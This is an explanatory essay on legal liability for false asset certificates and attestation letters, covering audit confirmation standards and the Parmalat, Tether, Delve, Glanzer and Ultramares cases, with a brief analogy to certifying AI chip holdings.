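# Liability for False Certificates of Another Party's Assets, from Bank Letters to AI Compute

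## What attestation letters are and who relies on them

An attestation letter, or certificate, is a signed statement by one party about what another party holds or has done, issued so that others can act on it. For example, a lender is about to lend $50 million to a borrower whose securities are in an account at a bank. The lender cannot see into the account, so it asks the bank, as custodian (a firm that keeps assets on someone else's behalf), to confirm in writing what the account holds, and it releases the money when the letter arrives. The bank is the certifier, the borrower is the subject and the lender is the relying party. If the account turns out to hold $5 million and the borrower is insolvent, the lender will try to recover its loss from whoever signed the letter. A firm that counted AI chips in a data centre for a lender or a regulator would be in the same position as the bank.

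Without such a letter, the lender has to rely on the borrower's own word. Moore & Van Allen's *A Lender's Guide To Fraud* (2026) recommends loan terms that require the borrower to report regularly on its collateral (the assets pledged for the loan), require one of its officers to certify the reports, and allow the lender to inspect on site. With an officer's certificate, the borrower is still vouching for itself, and the certificate is worth little if the officer is involved in the fraud. A third party's letter is better evidence if the third party has examined the assets.

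Checking the assets can also fail. Hoffman (2025), in *It's 10 pm. Do you know where your collateral is?*, describes Carriox, a company that went bankrupt in August 2025 owing hundreds of millions of dollars to HPS, a lender owned by BlackRock. Allegedly fake contracts with T-Mobile and other telecom companies secured the debt. HPS had a collateral agent to monitor the contracts and had hired two firms, including Deloitte, to verify the assets through random checks with customers, though one of the firms had to check only once a year. Four years passed between the first loan and the discovery. HPS realised that something was wrong when an employee visited Carriox's offices and found them closed.

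### What each signer vouches for

People use "certificate" for documents that promise very different things, and much litigation turns on the difference.

A balance confirmation is a bank's reply to an auditor who asks what the bank holds for a company. The bank vouches only that, according to its own records, an account in the company's name held a certain amount on a certain date. It gives no view on whether the company is solvent, and a letter limited to the balance leaves out what the company owes. *AS 2310* (2023), the confirmation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, has auditors consider also asking the bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees.

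An auditor's opinion covers more than a bank's confirmation does, but with less certainty about any single item. A company that publishes accounts asserts that its assets exist, that it has rights to them, that nothing has been left out and that the values are appropriate. The auditor gives an opinion that the accounts as a whole present the company fairly under the accounting rules. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, requires the auditor to gather enough evidence to give that opinion a reasonable basis. The bank's confirmation is part of that evidence, so the auditor relies on one certificate when issuing another, and a false balance in the first can carry over into the second.

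A custody examiner's certificate is closer to a stock-take. In the United States, investment advisers with custody of clients' money or securities generally undergo a surprise examination once a year. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Commission Guidance Regarding Independent Public Accountant Engagements Performed Pursuant to Rule 206(4)-2* (2010), an independent accountant picks the day, gives no notice and varies the timing from year to year. For a sample of accounts, the accountant asks the custodian what it holds, asks the clients what they have and what they paid in or withdrew, and reconciles the answers with the adviser's books. The certificate gives an opinion on whether a qualified custodian held the assets in properly named accounts on the examination date, and whether the adviser had kept the required records since the last examination. Exempt advisers include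 those who have custody only because they may deduct their fees from client accounts, according to the SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 (2025) Supporting Statement* (2025).

In a warehouse receipt, the operator attests that it took in a stated quantity of physical goods, such as copper or grain, of a stated description. Traders borrow against these receipts, and HFW's *Warehouse Receipt Fraud And Duplicate Financing* (2026) observes that lenders can typically verify the goods only through the operator's own records and attestations. There is also generally no central public register of receipts. Even if a receipt describes the copper correctly, other banks may be lending against the same copper.

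In the fifth document, a security-controls report, the signer vouches for a system. An adviser that keeps client assets itself, or leaves them with a related company, must obtain a yearly report in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether the custodian's controls are suitably designed and have worked over the period. Technology companies commission a similar document, the SOC 2 report, about the controls that protect their customers' data. An opinion on controls does not verify the assets themselves, so anyone who treats it as proof of the assets is relying on something the signer never vouched for. For advisers, the SEC guidance also requires the accountant to verify that the custodian's figures reconcile with those of an outside custodian, such as a securities depository, which is closer to a count of the assets.

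### How much checking lies behind a signature

Accountants grade their engagements by the assurance that they give. Suppose that a company claims to own 1,000 bars of silver.

With reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state that the company held 1,000 bars, in all material respects. Audits and the SEC's internal control report provide this level of assurance. It is high, but an accountant who tests samples can still miss a well-hidden fraud. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questioning staff and comparing figures, and it supports only the weaker conclusion that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest that the number is wrong. Reviews of interim accounts are a familiar example. *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), describes a proposed report format that would explain more clearly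 how such a review differs from an audit.

Under agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. "We opened 40 crates and found one bar in each" is a complete report of this kind. The reader must judge what it implies about the other 960 bars.

A balance confirmation is not on this scale, because the bank reports its own records and does not test anyone else's. Auditing standards bind the auditor who requests the confirmation but set no level of care for the bank, so any care the bank owes must come from contract or the general law.

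### What the confirmation standards require

Auditors still value the bank's answer highly. The PCAOB gives two general reasons: evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company rather than from inside it, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else.

A pending US prosecution illustrates the second. IBTimes UK's *Cantor Group Head Arrested Over Alleged $100M Bank Fraud* describes prosecutors' allegation that Mahender Makhijani, who controls a California lending firm, or a subordinate used Adobe software to alter genuine title insurance policies. The altered policies allegedly showed his firm as having first claim on properties where other creditors ranked ahead. Someone then allegedly printed and rescanned the pages to hide the edits, and the firm submitted them to a bank that had advanced nearly $100 million. Makhijani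 has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is right, the insurer issued accurate policies, but the bank received false ones because the subject could alter them before delivery.

AS 2310 is meant to keep the audited company from interfering with confirmations. The auditor chooses the items to confirm, sends the request directly to the confirming party and receives the reply directly from it. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again, this time to the auditor. A reply that comes from an unexpected address or has no signature is a sign of possible interception, and an oral answer counts as no answer. Many auditors send requests and receive replies through an electronic intermediary. They must check its controls against tampering, and they may not use it if the audited company could override those controls.

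Under the standard, the auditor should also obtain confirmation of cash held by third parties and money owed by customers, or read the information directly in the outside party's records. If experience suggests that customers will not reply, the auditor may use indirect evidence of the debts, such as later payments and shipping documents, but the standard does not allow this for cash. The PCAOB adopted these rules in September 2023, and they apply to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

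ISA 505, the international counterpart, leaves more to the auditor's judgement. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 505, External Confirmations* (2026), New Zealand's version, requires auditors to consider whether to seek confirmations but allows them to decide against it. Auditors who do seek them must keep control of the requests, investigate any discrepancy, and find other evidence if no reply comes. If managers refuse to let a request go out, the auditor must ask why, test the reason, and consider whether the refusal points to fraud.

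The two regimes also differ on negative confirmations, which ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. AS 2310 never lets an auditor rely on them alone. The New Zealand text allows it when the risk is low, there are many small, similar balances, few exceptions are likely, and nothing suggests that recipients will ignore the request. CPA Ireland's *IAASA issue revised ISA (Ireland) 505* records that Ireland has banned them. The IAASB is revising the international text. It discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and plans a public consultation from February 2027. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the first quarter of 2028.

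These measures protect the letter in transit but do much less to stop a certifier from writing something false. XRB acknowledges that a confirming party may agree to the stated figure without verifying it, and suggests a blank form on which the certifier has to fill in the amount. Fewer people reply to a blank form, however, because it takes more effort.

### Fault, and the three kinds of proceeding

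In the earlier example, the bank's letter stated that an account held $50 million when it held $5 million. The letter is false whatever the cause, but the bank's legal position depends on how the misstatement came about.

If the bank did everything properly but a flaw that no reasonable check would have caught corrupted its ledger, it is liable only under a rule that requires no fault. One example of such a rule is the West Virginia Legislature's *§46-7-203. Liability for nonreceipt or misdescription*, which enacts a section of the Uniform Commercial Code. It lets a good-faith buyer of a warehouse receipt who relies on its description recover from the issuer the damage caused by missing or misdescribed goods, and it does not mention carelessness. The issuer can protect itself with a conspicuous statement that it does not know whether the goods arrived or match the description.

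A clerk may instead have copied the $50 million from the request without opening the account. That is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and it makes the bank liable only to people to whom it owed a duty of care. If a colleague had warned the clerk that the customer was emptying the account, and the clerk signed without checking, the fault is recklessness, which means making a statement without caring whether it is true, or ignoring an obvious risk that it is false. The last possibility is knowledge, where the clerk had seen the $5 million and still signed for $50 million. The SEC alleged similar conduct by vendors, who it said had "aided and abetted" a fraud at a Royal Ahold subsidiary, in the words of Compliance Week, by signing false audit confirmations.

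Which of these someone has to prove depends on the law that applies and on who brings the case. In a private claim, the person who lost money seeks compensation. In a regulatory action, an agency such as the SEC seeks penalties, disgorgement (an order to give up the profit from a violation) or a ban from the industry. Only a prosecution can lead to prison, and the state has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

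A single collapse can lead to criminal charges, regulatory action and private lawsuits. Tricolor, a US company that sold used cars on credit to buyers with poor credit records, failed in September 2025. Federal prosecutors charged four former executives over an alleged seven-year scheme worth nearly a billion dollars, according to Mondaq's *Colorblind?*. On August 18, 2026, the SEC filed fraud claims against three former executives. Its complaint, as summarised by Moore & Van Allen, alleges that Tricolor pledged the same car loans twice and overstated its collateral by about $800 million. Investors in bonds backed by the loans sued several banks that had lent to Tricolor and sold its bonds. Tricolor was bankrupt, so the investors pursued firms that could still pay, which is also why certifiers attract private claims.

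### Who chooses and pays the certifier

In most of these arrangements, the subject chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier that reports bad news may lose the client, while the loss from a false report falls on someone else. Economists have measured the effect of this incentive in a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. Even a custodian that earns nothing from a confirmation letter wants to keep the account. Close commercial or ownership ties between the certifier and the subject make the problem worse. HFW warns that when a warehouse operator has such ties to the borrower, the check that an independent third party would provide is missing.

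Under the US custody rule, the adviser hires and pays the accountant who examines it, but the rule limits the power this gives the adviser. The accountant chooses the examination date, files a certificate with the SEC within 120 days, and reports any material discrepancy to the agency within one business day of finding it. The adviser can still dismiss the accountant, but if it does, or if the accountant resigns, the accountant must file a statement with the SEC within four business days explaining any problems with the scope or procedure of the examination that contributed to the departure.

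On October 1, 2026 the SEC proposed to drop one of the rule's safeguards, the condition that accounting firms register with the PCAOB and submit to its inspections before they can perform certain custody-rule audits and examinations. The accountant would still have to be independent. According to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026), the agency reasons that PCAOB inspections concentrate on audits of public companies and do not cover work that only the custody rule requires. If so, the condition provided less scrutiny than it appeared to. Comments are due by December 7, 2026, according to Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026).

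A lender who writes to a borrower's bank has none of these protections unless a contract provides them. The bank will often answer only with its customer's permission, and it risks losing that customer's business.

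## When a certificate is false

A statement that a borrower's bank account holds $50 million can mislead a lender in four ways. The borrower may have forged a letter from the bank. The bank may have written the letter but got the balance wrong. The balance may be right only because the borrower borrowed the money that morning and will return it the next day. Or an accountant may report having checked the balance with the bank without ever contacting it. The lender can lose the same amount in each case, but whom it can sue and what it has to prove will differ.

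### A letter the certifier never wrote

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003 after a forgery was discovered. Its books recorded that Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, had €3.95 billion of cash and securities in an account at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The SEC alleged that the account did not exist, that the bank's confirmation was forged, and that Bonlat's auditors had relied on it to certify the company's 2002 accounts. Italian prosecutors confirmed that the forgers had used a scanner to forge the bank's documents, according to The CFO's *Parmalat*.

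The fraud came out when Bank of America said that it was not holding the money and that the document was not authentic, as Just Food reported at the time. Parmalat acknowledged the shortfall on December 19 and filed for bankruptcy protection five days later.

According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, Parmalat's finance chief, Fausto Tonna, admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely fictitious, as were its books and the statements for the non-existent account. The SEC alleged that by the end of 2002 Bonlat carried about $7 billion of worthless assets, and that Parmalat sold more than $1 billion of debt to US investors using false accounts. Parmalat settled in July 2004 and agreed to a permanent injunction, according to the SEC (2004).

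Bank of America had made no statement about Bonlat, so the forged letter would not ordinarily give an investor a claim against the bank. The investor could instead sue the forgers, who may have no money, or the auditors. The auditors' certificate was genuine, but it was false because they had relied on a forgery. A negligence claim against them would depend on whether careful auditors would have noticed. One warning sign was that Parmalat kept selling debt while reporting a large and growing pile of cash, and by 2001 investors were asking why. The SEC alleged that the company replied in writing that it held the cash "for several reasons" and could readily draw on it.

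If someone alters a genuine document in transit, as prosecutors allege in the Makhijani case, the altered words are also a forgery. Auditors can guard well against both kinds of forgery by corresponding directly with the bank, as AS 2310 requires.

### A genuine letter with a false fact in it

Santos, Postal & Co., a US accounting firm, carried out the surprise custody examinations of SFX Financial Advisory Management Enterprises, an investment adviser whose president was secretly stealing from the accounts of professional athletes. According to the SEC's *Accounting Firm, Partner Conducted Deficient Surprise Exams* (2016), the accountants falsely stated in one filing that a qualified custodian held the clients' assets. The accountants wrote the statement and filed it with the regulator themselves, so it was not a forgery. According to the SEC, vendors in the Royal Ahold case also signed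 genuine audit confirmations with false contents.

The relying party knows whom to pursue in such a case, and the dispute is then about whether the signer was careless, was reckless or knew the truth. The outcome may also depend on what the signer asserted. Suppose a corrupted ledger shows $50 million of securities in an account that contains $5 million. The sentence "The account holds $50 million of securities" would be false, but "Our records show $50 million of securities" would be true. A lender who received the second sentence would have to argue that any sensible reader would take it as a statement about the securities themselves, and the bank would answer that it had promised only to report what its ledger showed.

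### A true balance that misleads

Tether issues a stablecoin, a digital token that it promises to redeem at a fixed price of one US dollar. In 2017 the company was telling customers that it held a dollar in reserve for every token. That summer, rumours spread online that the token was struggling to hold its price. Tether and Bitfinex, a crypto exchange with the same owners and managers, responded by hiring the accounting firm Friedman LLP to verify the reserves publicly, according to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*.

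The New York Attorney General and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, later traced the money. Wells Fargo had stopped clearing payments for the two companies in March 2017, and for months Tether had no ordinary bank account. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, Tether's general counsel held money in trust for the company in an account that never contained more than $61.5 million that summer. About $382 million more was in Bitfinex's accounts, mixed with the exchange's own money and its customers' money. By September 15, at least 442,481,760 tokens were in circulation, so the trust account could have covered about 14 cents of each dollar promised.

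Tether chose September 15 for the check, and its principals knew the date in advance. On that day Tether opened an account in its own name, and Bitfinex transferred $382,064,782 into it. The New York Attorney General's office, quoted in The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million* (2021), said the money arrived on the morning of Friedman's check. Friedman verified the reserves as of that evening, at 8pm according to Gerard, a blogger critical of Tether. With the transfer, the two accounts could have held up to about $443.6 million, just enough to cover the tokens.

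The balances Friedman saw could all have been accurate and still misleading. A customer cares about one evening's balance only as evidence of what Tether held on other days, and the evening of September 15 was unlike the days before it. The CFTC compared Tether's bank balances with its tokens from September 2016 to November 2018 and found a shortfall on 573 of 791 days.

The companies' lawyer, Jason Weinstein, told The Block that New York's findings concerned only the nature and timing of certain disclosures, and that the Attorney General had not found that Tether ever issued tokens without backing. His point is fair as to whether the dollars existed, but it does not address who held them. Until the transfer, Tether's books showed the $382 million as a debt that Bitfinex owed it. If Bitfinex had failed on September 14, most of the backing for the tokens would have been a claim against an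 insolvent exchange.

A true statement can quickly go out of date, as happened after a second review in 2018. A law firm compared the balances in two of Tether's bank accounts with the number of tokens in circulation on June 1, using information supplied by Tether or public on the blockchain. In October, Tether cited the review as confirmation that dollars had fully backed the tokens on that date. On November 1, it announced that the dollars were safely in its bank accounts. According to the New York Attorney General's office, the tokens were no longer fully backed from the next day. Tether transferred $625 million of its reserves to Bitfinex that month because a payment processor holding much of the exchange's money could not or would not return it.

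Tether and Bitfinex settled with New York in February 2021 for $18.5 million and admitted no wrongdoing. That October, Tether agreed to pay a further $41 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the CFTC (2021). Friedman was not a party to either settlement. A certifier that does not know the subject has staged a balance may have done nothing worse than accept a narrow task. Its position is weaker if it knew when the money arrived and left that out. In Tether's case, a request for the account's history would have shown that the account was new and had none. A surprise date, as under the US custody rule, makes staging harder, and it would also help against a company that rented AI chips for the day of a count.

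### What proof-of-reserves reports leave out

Many crypto companies have paid for reports showing that they hold the assets they claim. Even with an accurate report, customers may learn little about whether they will get their money back. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 14,000 bitcoin and proves to an accountant that it controls 10,000. Customers will lose money in a run, but a report that covers only the assets will not include the shortfall. The exchange could also borrow 4,000 bitcoin for the day of the check, show 14,000, and return the borrowed coins the next morning.

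In *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), staff in the PCAOB's Office of the Investor Advocate warned that the procedures behind proof-of-reserve reports likely do not cover what the company owes, what rights its customers have, or whether it borrowed the assets. The reports cover one moment, so they give no assurance that the company did not lend or spend the assets afterwards. They also give no assurance about its internal controls. Managers can decide whether to publish the result.

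Some of these reports come from accounting firms registered with the PCAOB, which may make them look like audits. The staff pointed out that PCAOB auditing standards do not apply to the work and that PCAOB inspectors do not review it. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the crypto company decides what the accountant checks. The SEC has also warned investors not to treat such reports as a substitute for a real audit, and gave "GAAP audit" as an example of a label that can confuse investors.

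The PCAOB staff went a little too far in concluding that the reports provide no "meaningful assurance" to investors or the public. A competent count rules out assets that never existed, and would have caught Parmalat. But it does not rule out borrowed assets or debts larger than the assets, which customers of a crypto exchange have most reason to fear.

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, sets stricter requirements for stablecoin issuers. Licensed issuers must hold at least one dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens, in cash, short-term Treasury bills and similar assets. The Act also restricts them from pledging or reusing those reserves. Each month, an issuer must publish the number of tokens outstanding and the make-up of its reserves, and have a registered public accounting firm examine the figures. Its chief executive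 and chief financial officer must certify the report to the regulator, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Issuers with more than $50 billion of tokens outstanding must also publish audited annual accounts.

These rules address several of the omissions that the PCAOB staff listed, since they show the tokens owed alongside the assets and make named people responsible for the comparison. But the monthly figures still describe a date known in advance, so the accountant has to check transfers before and after month-end to catch one like Bitfinex's. The Act also does not require an exchange that holds customers' bitcoin to prove that it has enough.

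### Checks that nobody carried out

A certificate usually contains two claims, one about the assets and one about the work the signer did to check them. The second can be false even if every asset is in place. In another of its filings, Santos, Postal stated that it had complied with certain procedures to verify client assets, but the SEC found that it had not. The firm had not asked SFX's clients to confirm their deposits and withdrawals, a step that can reveal thefts hidden in the adviser's own books. Santos, Postal and its partner Joseph Scolaro settled without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted suspensions from SEC work and modest financial penalties.

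A false account of the work harms the relying party because it removes a reason to look further. If a certificate falsely says that an accountant has contacted the bank, a lender who might otherwise have contacted the bank will probably save the expense.

Similar allegations, on a much larger scale, surfaced in 2026 about security-controls reports. Delve, a US start-up, sold software that it said could get a company through a SOC 2 examination in days. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), by an anonymous group that includes former customers, analysed reports that leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports among them, 493 contained the same sentence about software for scanning devices, and 492 contained the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies.

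The accountants' conclusions are stronger evidence than the shared sentences, which have drawn the most attention. Those sentences come from the part of the report in which a company describes its own systems, and customers of one software supplier might well start from the same template. DeepDelver counted 259 reports of the type in which an accountant tests controls over a period of months. All 259 stated that the accountant could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred, and all omitted the same word from that sentence. They also all stated that no customer had left and that staff and roles had not changed significantly. Some drafts contained the accountant's tests and verdict before the company had supplied a description of itself.

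Delve denies the allegations. In an email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the claims were false, the leaked files were drafts, and the validity of customers' reports was unaffected. Delve also says it has never signed an audit report. Accorp, the audit firm that DeepDelver links to many of the reports, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

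The leaked files are drafts, so they cannot show on their own whether the signed reports were false. The signed reports could be sound if accountants later tested each company's controls and replaced the standard text with their own findings. But if the accountants signed the drafts unchanged, they reported tests they had not carried out. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the accountants' working papers would settle the question.

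Delve's point about signatures also has some legal force. A company that only prepared the text would not be the issuer of a false certificate, so someone suing it would have to make a different claim, for example that it deceived its own customers or knowingly helped the signer deceive others.

Those customers may be partly to blame. DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken too long, and kept quiet when the answers it sent to a business partner were untrue. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. A hospital supplier legally required to protect patient records, for instance, does not meet that duty by holding a report that says it does. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that readers of SOC 2 reports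 ask whether the findings make sense, and says that zero incidents across hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny, although a reader with only one report could not have noticed that pattern.

WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, cut ties with it and that a class action followed, though a lawsuit does not prove its allegations.

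### When an opinion misleads

Certifiers often write "in our opinion" before the important sentence. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court answered whether an opinion can be false. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued over payments the company had received from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares claimed that Omnicare's statement was false and misleading.

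The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion is untrue if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false supporting fact. It can also mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its inquiry or knowledge, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be honest, but investors would expect it to have a firmer basis.

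Suppose, then, that an accountant writes "in our opinion the assets exist" about $50 million of securities.

- If the accountant privately thinks that the securities are missing, the statement is false, since the accountant does not hold the opinion.
- "In our opinion the assets exist, because the custodian confirmed them to us" contains a fact. If the custodian confirmed nothing, that part is false however sincere the opinion.
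- If the accountant believes that the securities exist but has seen only a spreadsheet from the borrower, the opinion probably misleads by omission. A reader would expect an accountant to have asked the custodian or done something equivalent.
- If the accountant did ask, and the custodian replied that the account was nearly empty, leaving that reply out would be misleading for the same reason.

The test also protects certifiers. The Court said that investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion, so an accountant who weighed one ambiguous document against much solid evidence need not mention that document. Readers must also read the statement with its qualifications and the customs of the trade in mind. A lender who reads "In our opinion the assets exist, based solely on a schedule prepared by the borrower" can see how little work the certifier did. The lender may decide that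 such a letter is worthless, but it would struggle to show that the certifier hid the basis for the opinion.

*Omnicare* interprets section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the documents that companies file when they offer securities to the public. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied the *Omnicare* test to an auditor's report in *Querub v. Moore Stephens Hong Kong*, but that order does not bind later courts. A lender suing over a private letter would have to use other law, where *Omnicare* is at most a persuasive guide. The test is also hard to meet, because the person suing must identify the particular facts that the opinion left out. Those facts are usually in the certifier's working papers, which the lender is unlikely to have seen when it files the claim.

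## Careless certificates and money lost by people who relied on them

A lender that loses money through a careless certificate usually has no contract with the certifier, because the borrower ordered and paid for the certificate. In the nineteenth-century United States, that normally defeated the lender's claim. In *Savings Bank v. Ward*, a lawyer working for a borrower carelessly certified the borrower's title to some land. The borrower became insolvent, and the lender sued the lawyer. Justice Clifford of the US Supreme Court wrote that the lawyer was not liable, because there had been no fraud or collusion and he had no contract with the lender. Lawyers call this contractual link privity. Later cases over lost money have mostly been about how close to a contract the relationship between certifier and reader has to be. Courts apply different rules when a careless certificate leads to physical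 injury.

### The weighers and the beans

In *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo (1922), a judge on New York's highest court, allowed a claim without privity. An importer had sold 905 bags of beans to Glanzer Brothers, a firm of New York merchants, at a price that depended on a certificate from public weighers. The importer hired and paid the weighers, told them who the buyers were, and asked them to send the buyers a copy of the certificate.

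The weighers certified 228,380 pounds of beans. Buyer and seller then took 17 bags, weighing 4,136 pounds, out of the sale. Glanzer paid for the remaining 224,244 pounds at 10½ cents a pound, according to Page in an earlier *Glanzer v. Shepard* judgment. When Glanzer resold the beans over the next few months, the same weighers weighed them again and found 11,854 pounds fewer, or about 5 percent. Glanzer sued them for $1,261.26, the amount it had overpaid.

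One appeal court told Glanzer to pursue the seller instead, a second disagreed, and Cardozo's court found for Glanzer. The weighers had held themselves out to the public as skilled. They knew the buyers would rely on the certificate when paying, and sent them a copy for that purpose. The buyers' reliance was therefore "the end and aim of the transaction", and the law imposed a duty to weigh carefully for their benefit, regardless of who paid for the weighing. Cardozo compared the weighers to a surgeon who treats a child carelessly and is liable to the child even though the father paid. He added that someone who answers a question casually, as a courtesy, might not owe the same duty as someone who issues a deliberate certificate.

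Goldberg (2002), in *A Reexamination of Glanzer v. Shepard*, found large gaps in the trial record. Nobody had proved what the weighers did wrong, so the court in effect presumed carelessness from the size of the error. The weighers suggested that the beans had dried out, that some had fallen from damaged bags, or that the second weighing was of a different batch, but they did not persuade the trial judge. The record also does not show why Glanzer failed to recover the money from the seller, the normal remedy. The sale contract may have made the weighers' figure final between buyer and seller, as many commodity contracts do, which would have left Glanzer with only the weighers to sue.

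### Auditors and an unknown lender

Nine years later Cardozo reached the opposite result in a case about auditors. Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that borrowed heavily, hired the accountants Touche, Niven to certify its balance sheet for the end of 1923. The balance sheet showed a net worth of $1,070,715.26, but Stern was insolvent. One of its employees had written $706,843.07 of fictitious sales into the ledger by hand. The only support for the entry was 17 invoices that lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers, and a jury could conclude that nobody at Touche had looked at them.

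Touche gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. Stern showed one to Ultramares, a finance company that had asked for a certified balance sheet before it would lend. Ultramares made a series of loans and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. A jury awarded it $187,576.32 for the auditors' negligence. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, accepted that the audit had been careless but took the award away, because the auditors had owed Ultramares no duty of care. He argued as follows:

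1. The auditors knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks, suppliers and investors. They did not know which ones, how many, or for what deals.
2. If all of these readers could sue for carelessness, the auditors would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".
3. A very small fault could trigger that liability, such as a slip or a failure to see through someone else's forgery.
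4. The hazard would be so extreme that it is doubtful whether the law imposes a duty with such consequences.
5. No earlier case had gone so far. In *Glanzer* the weighers did their work mainly for the buyer, in a relationship close to a contract, whereas Touche did the audit mainly for Stern.
6. Extending the duty to every such reader would make liability for negligence almost as wide as liability for fraud. New York courts had repeatedly dismissed fraud claims by people who could prove only carelessness, and those people would have won simply by calling the same facts negligence. Lawyers who vouch for bonds and companies that insure land titles would become liable to strangers as well. Only the legislature should make so large a change.

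Cardozo concluded that a merely careless auditor is liable only to its client. He also doubted that a business person who receives a certificate for free, as one of many possible investors, would expect more.

He held that the auditors could still be liable for fraud. They had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books, and a jury could find that they had never checked. A certifier commits fraud if it claims knowledge it does not have, so the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

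The argument supports limiting the duty, but it does not show that the duty must be owed only to parties to the contract. Ultramares's own claim was not indeterminate, since it came from one lender with a known loss. But when the auditors signed, they could not know the total of all the claims that might follow. A court could address that problem by limiting the duty to readers the certifier knew about, or to deals of a size it knew about, and most US courts have since done something similar.

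### Insurance, price and control

Critics of *Ultramares* say that certifiers can insure against claims. In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), New Jersey's highest court said that accounting firms had apparently been able to insure against investors' claims under federal securities law. It expected them to do the same for negligence claims and to pass much of the cost on to their clients. Wisconsin's highest court added that if lenders cannot sue, they have to absorb bad loans or hire their own accountants, which makes credit more expensive for everyone.

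Lucas (1992), writing for California's highest court in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, rejected this reasoning. Nobody had shown him data to support the predictions. He argued that lenders and investors can spread their losses by diversifying, and that auditors might respond to wider liability by avoiding young industries in which many companies fail. But he too relied on academic commentary for his predictions. English judges have also lacked evidence. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, once refused to make a ship inspector liable to cargo owners, partly because an extra layer of insurance would make claims more expensive to settle. As Goldberg recounts, Lord Lloyd dissented and pointed out that nobody had produced evidence of the cost. On these authorities, the two sides of the insurance argument are about equally strong.

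A second objection to Cardozo's argument concerns price. If the law makes certifiers liable, they can charge enough to cover the risk or bargain their way out of it. This is easy for someone certifying the weight of beans, because the loss cannot be much more than the missing weight multiplied by the contract price. It is harder for an auditor who does not know what loans the client will seek. Lucas gave the example of an auditor who knows that the reader is considering a $10 million investment, and so can limit or avoid that specific risk, unlike one who has only been asked for an annual audit.

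A certifier's fee may suggest that it did not charge for the risk, even where it could have. SGS, an inspection company, charged a fertiliser seller $150 to check that three holds of a ship were clean. It missed some barley, the buyer rejected the cargo, and the seller claimed $2.4 million. The trial court inferred from the tiny fee that SGS had not taken on that risk in its contract. The appeal court rejected the inference, saying it was inconsistent with *Glanzer*. Goldberg, who had briefly advised SGS without pay, thinks the appeal court misread *Glanzer*, which decided only whether a weigher could be liable, not how much of a larger loss it should bear.

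The remaining objection is that certifiers have some control over who receives their letters, since they can address a letter to one reader and refuse to supply spare copies. Touche supplied 32 copies, and in *Bily* a partner at the audit firm Arthur Young personally delivered 100 printed sets of its opinion. Lucas replied that once the client has the report, only the client decides who sees it. The client does control the physical document, but the certifier can still state in it who may rely on it. A certifier that hands over 100 unrestricted copies has a weaker complaint about unknown readers than one that wrote to a single bank.

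Another of Lucas's reasons for protecting auditors was that an audit opinion involves judgement at every stage, so a critic can nearly always find fault with it after a company has failed. He also reasoned that lenders can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, contacting the auditor or asking for better security. But he accepted that a weight like the one in *Glanzer* is easy to check against a fixed standard. A custodian's statement of an account balance is much closer to a weight than to an audit opinion, because the custodian already has the ledger and needs little judgement to read it. Several of the best arguments for protecting auditors therefore apply only weakly to a bank that misstates a balance.

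### One false letter under three American tests

US states have adopted three main tests for deciding who can sue. New York's highest court set out that state's test, called near-privity, in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen & Co.* (1985). The accountant must have known that the report was for a particular purpose and that a known party was meant to rely on it for that purpose. The accountant must also have done something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party was relying on the report. The court decided two cases together, dismissing a claim by a lender that had never dealt with the auditor and allowing one by a lender that said it had met the auditor and spoken to it often.

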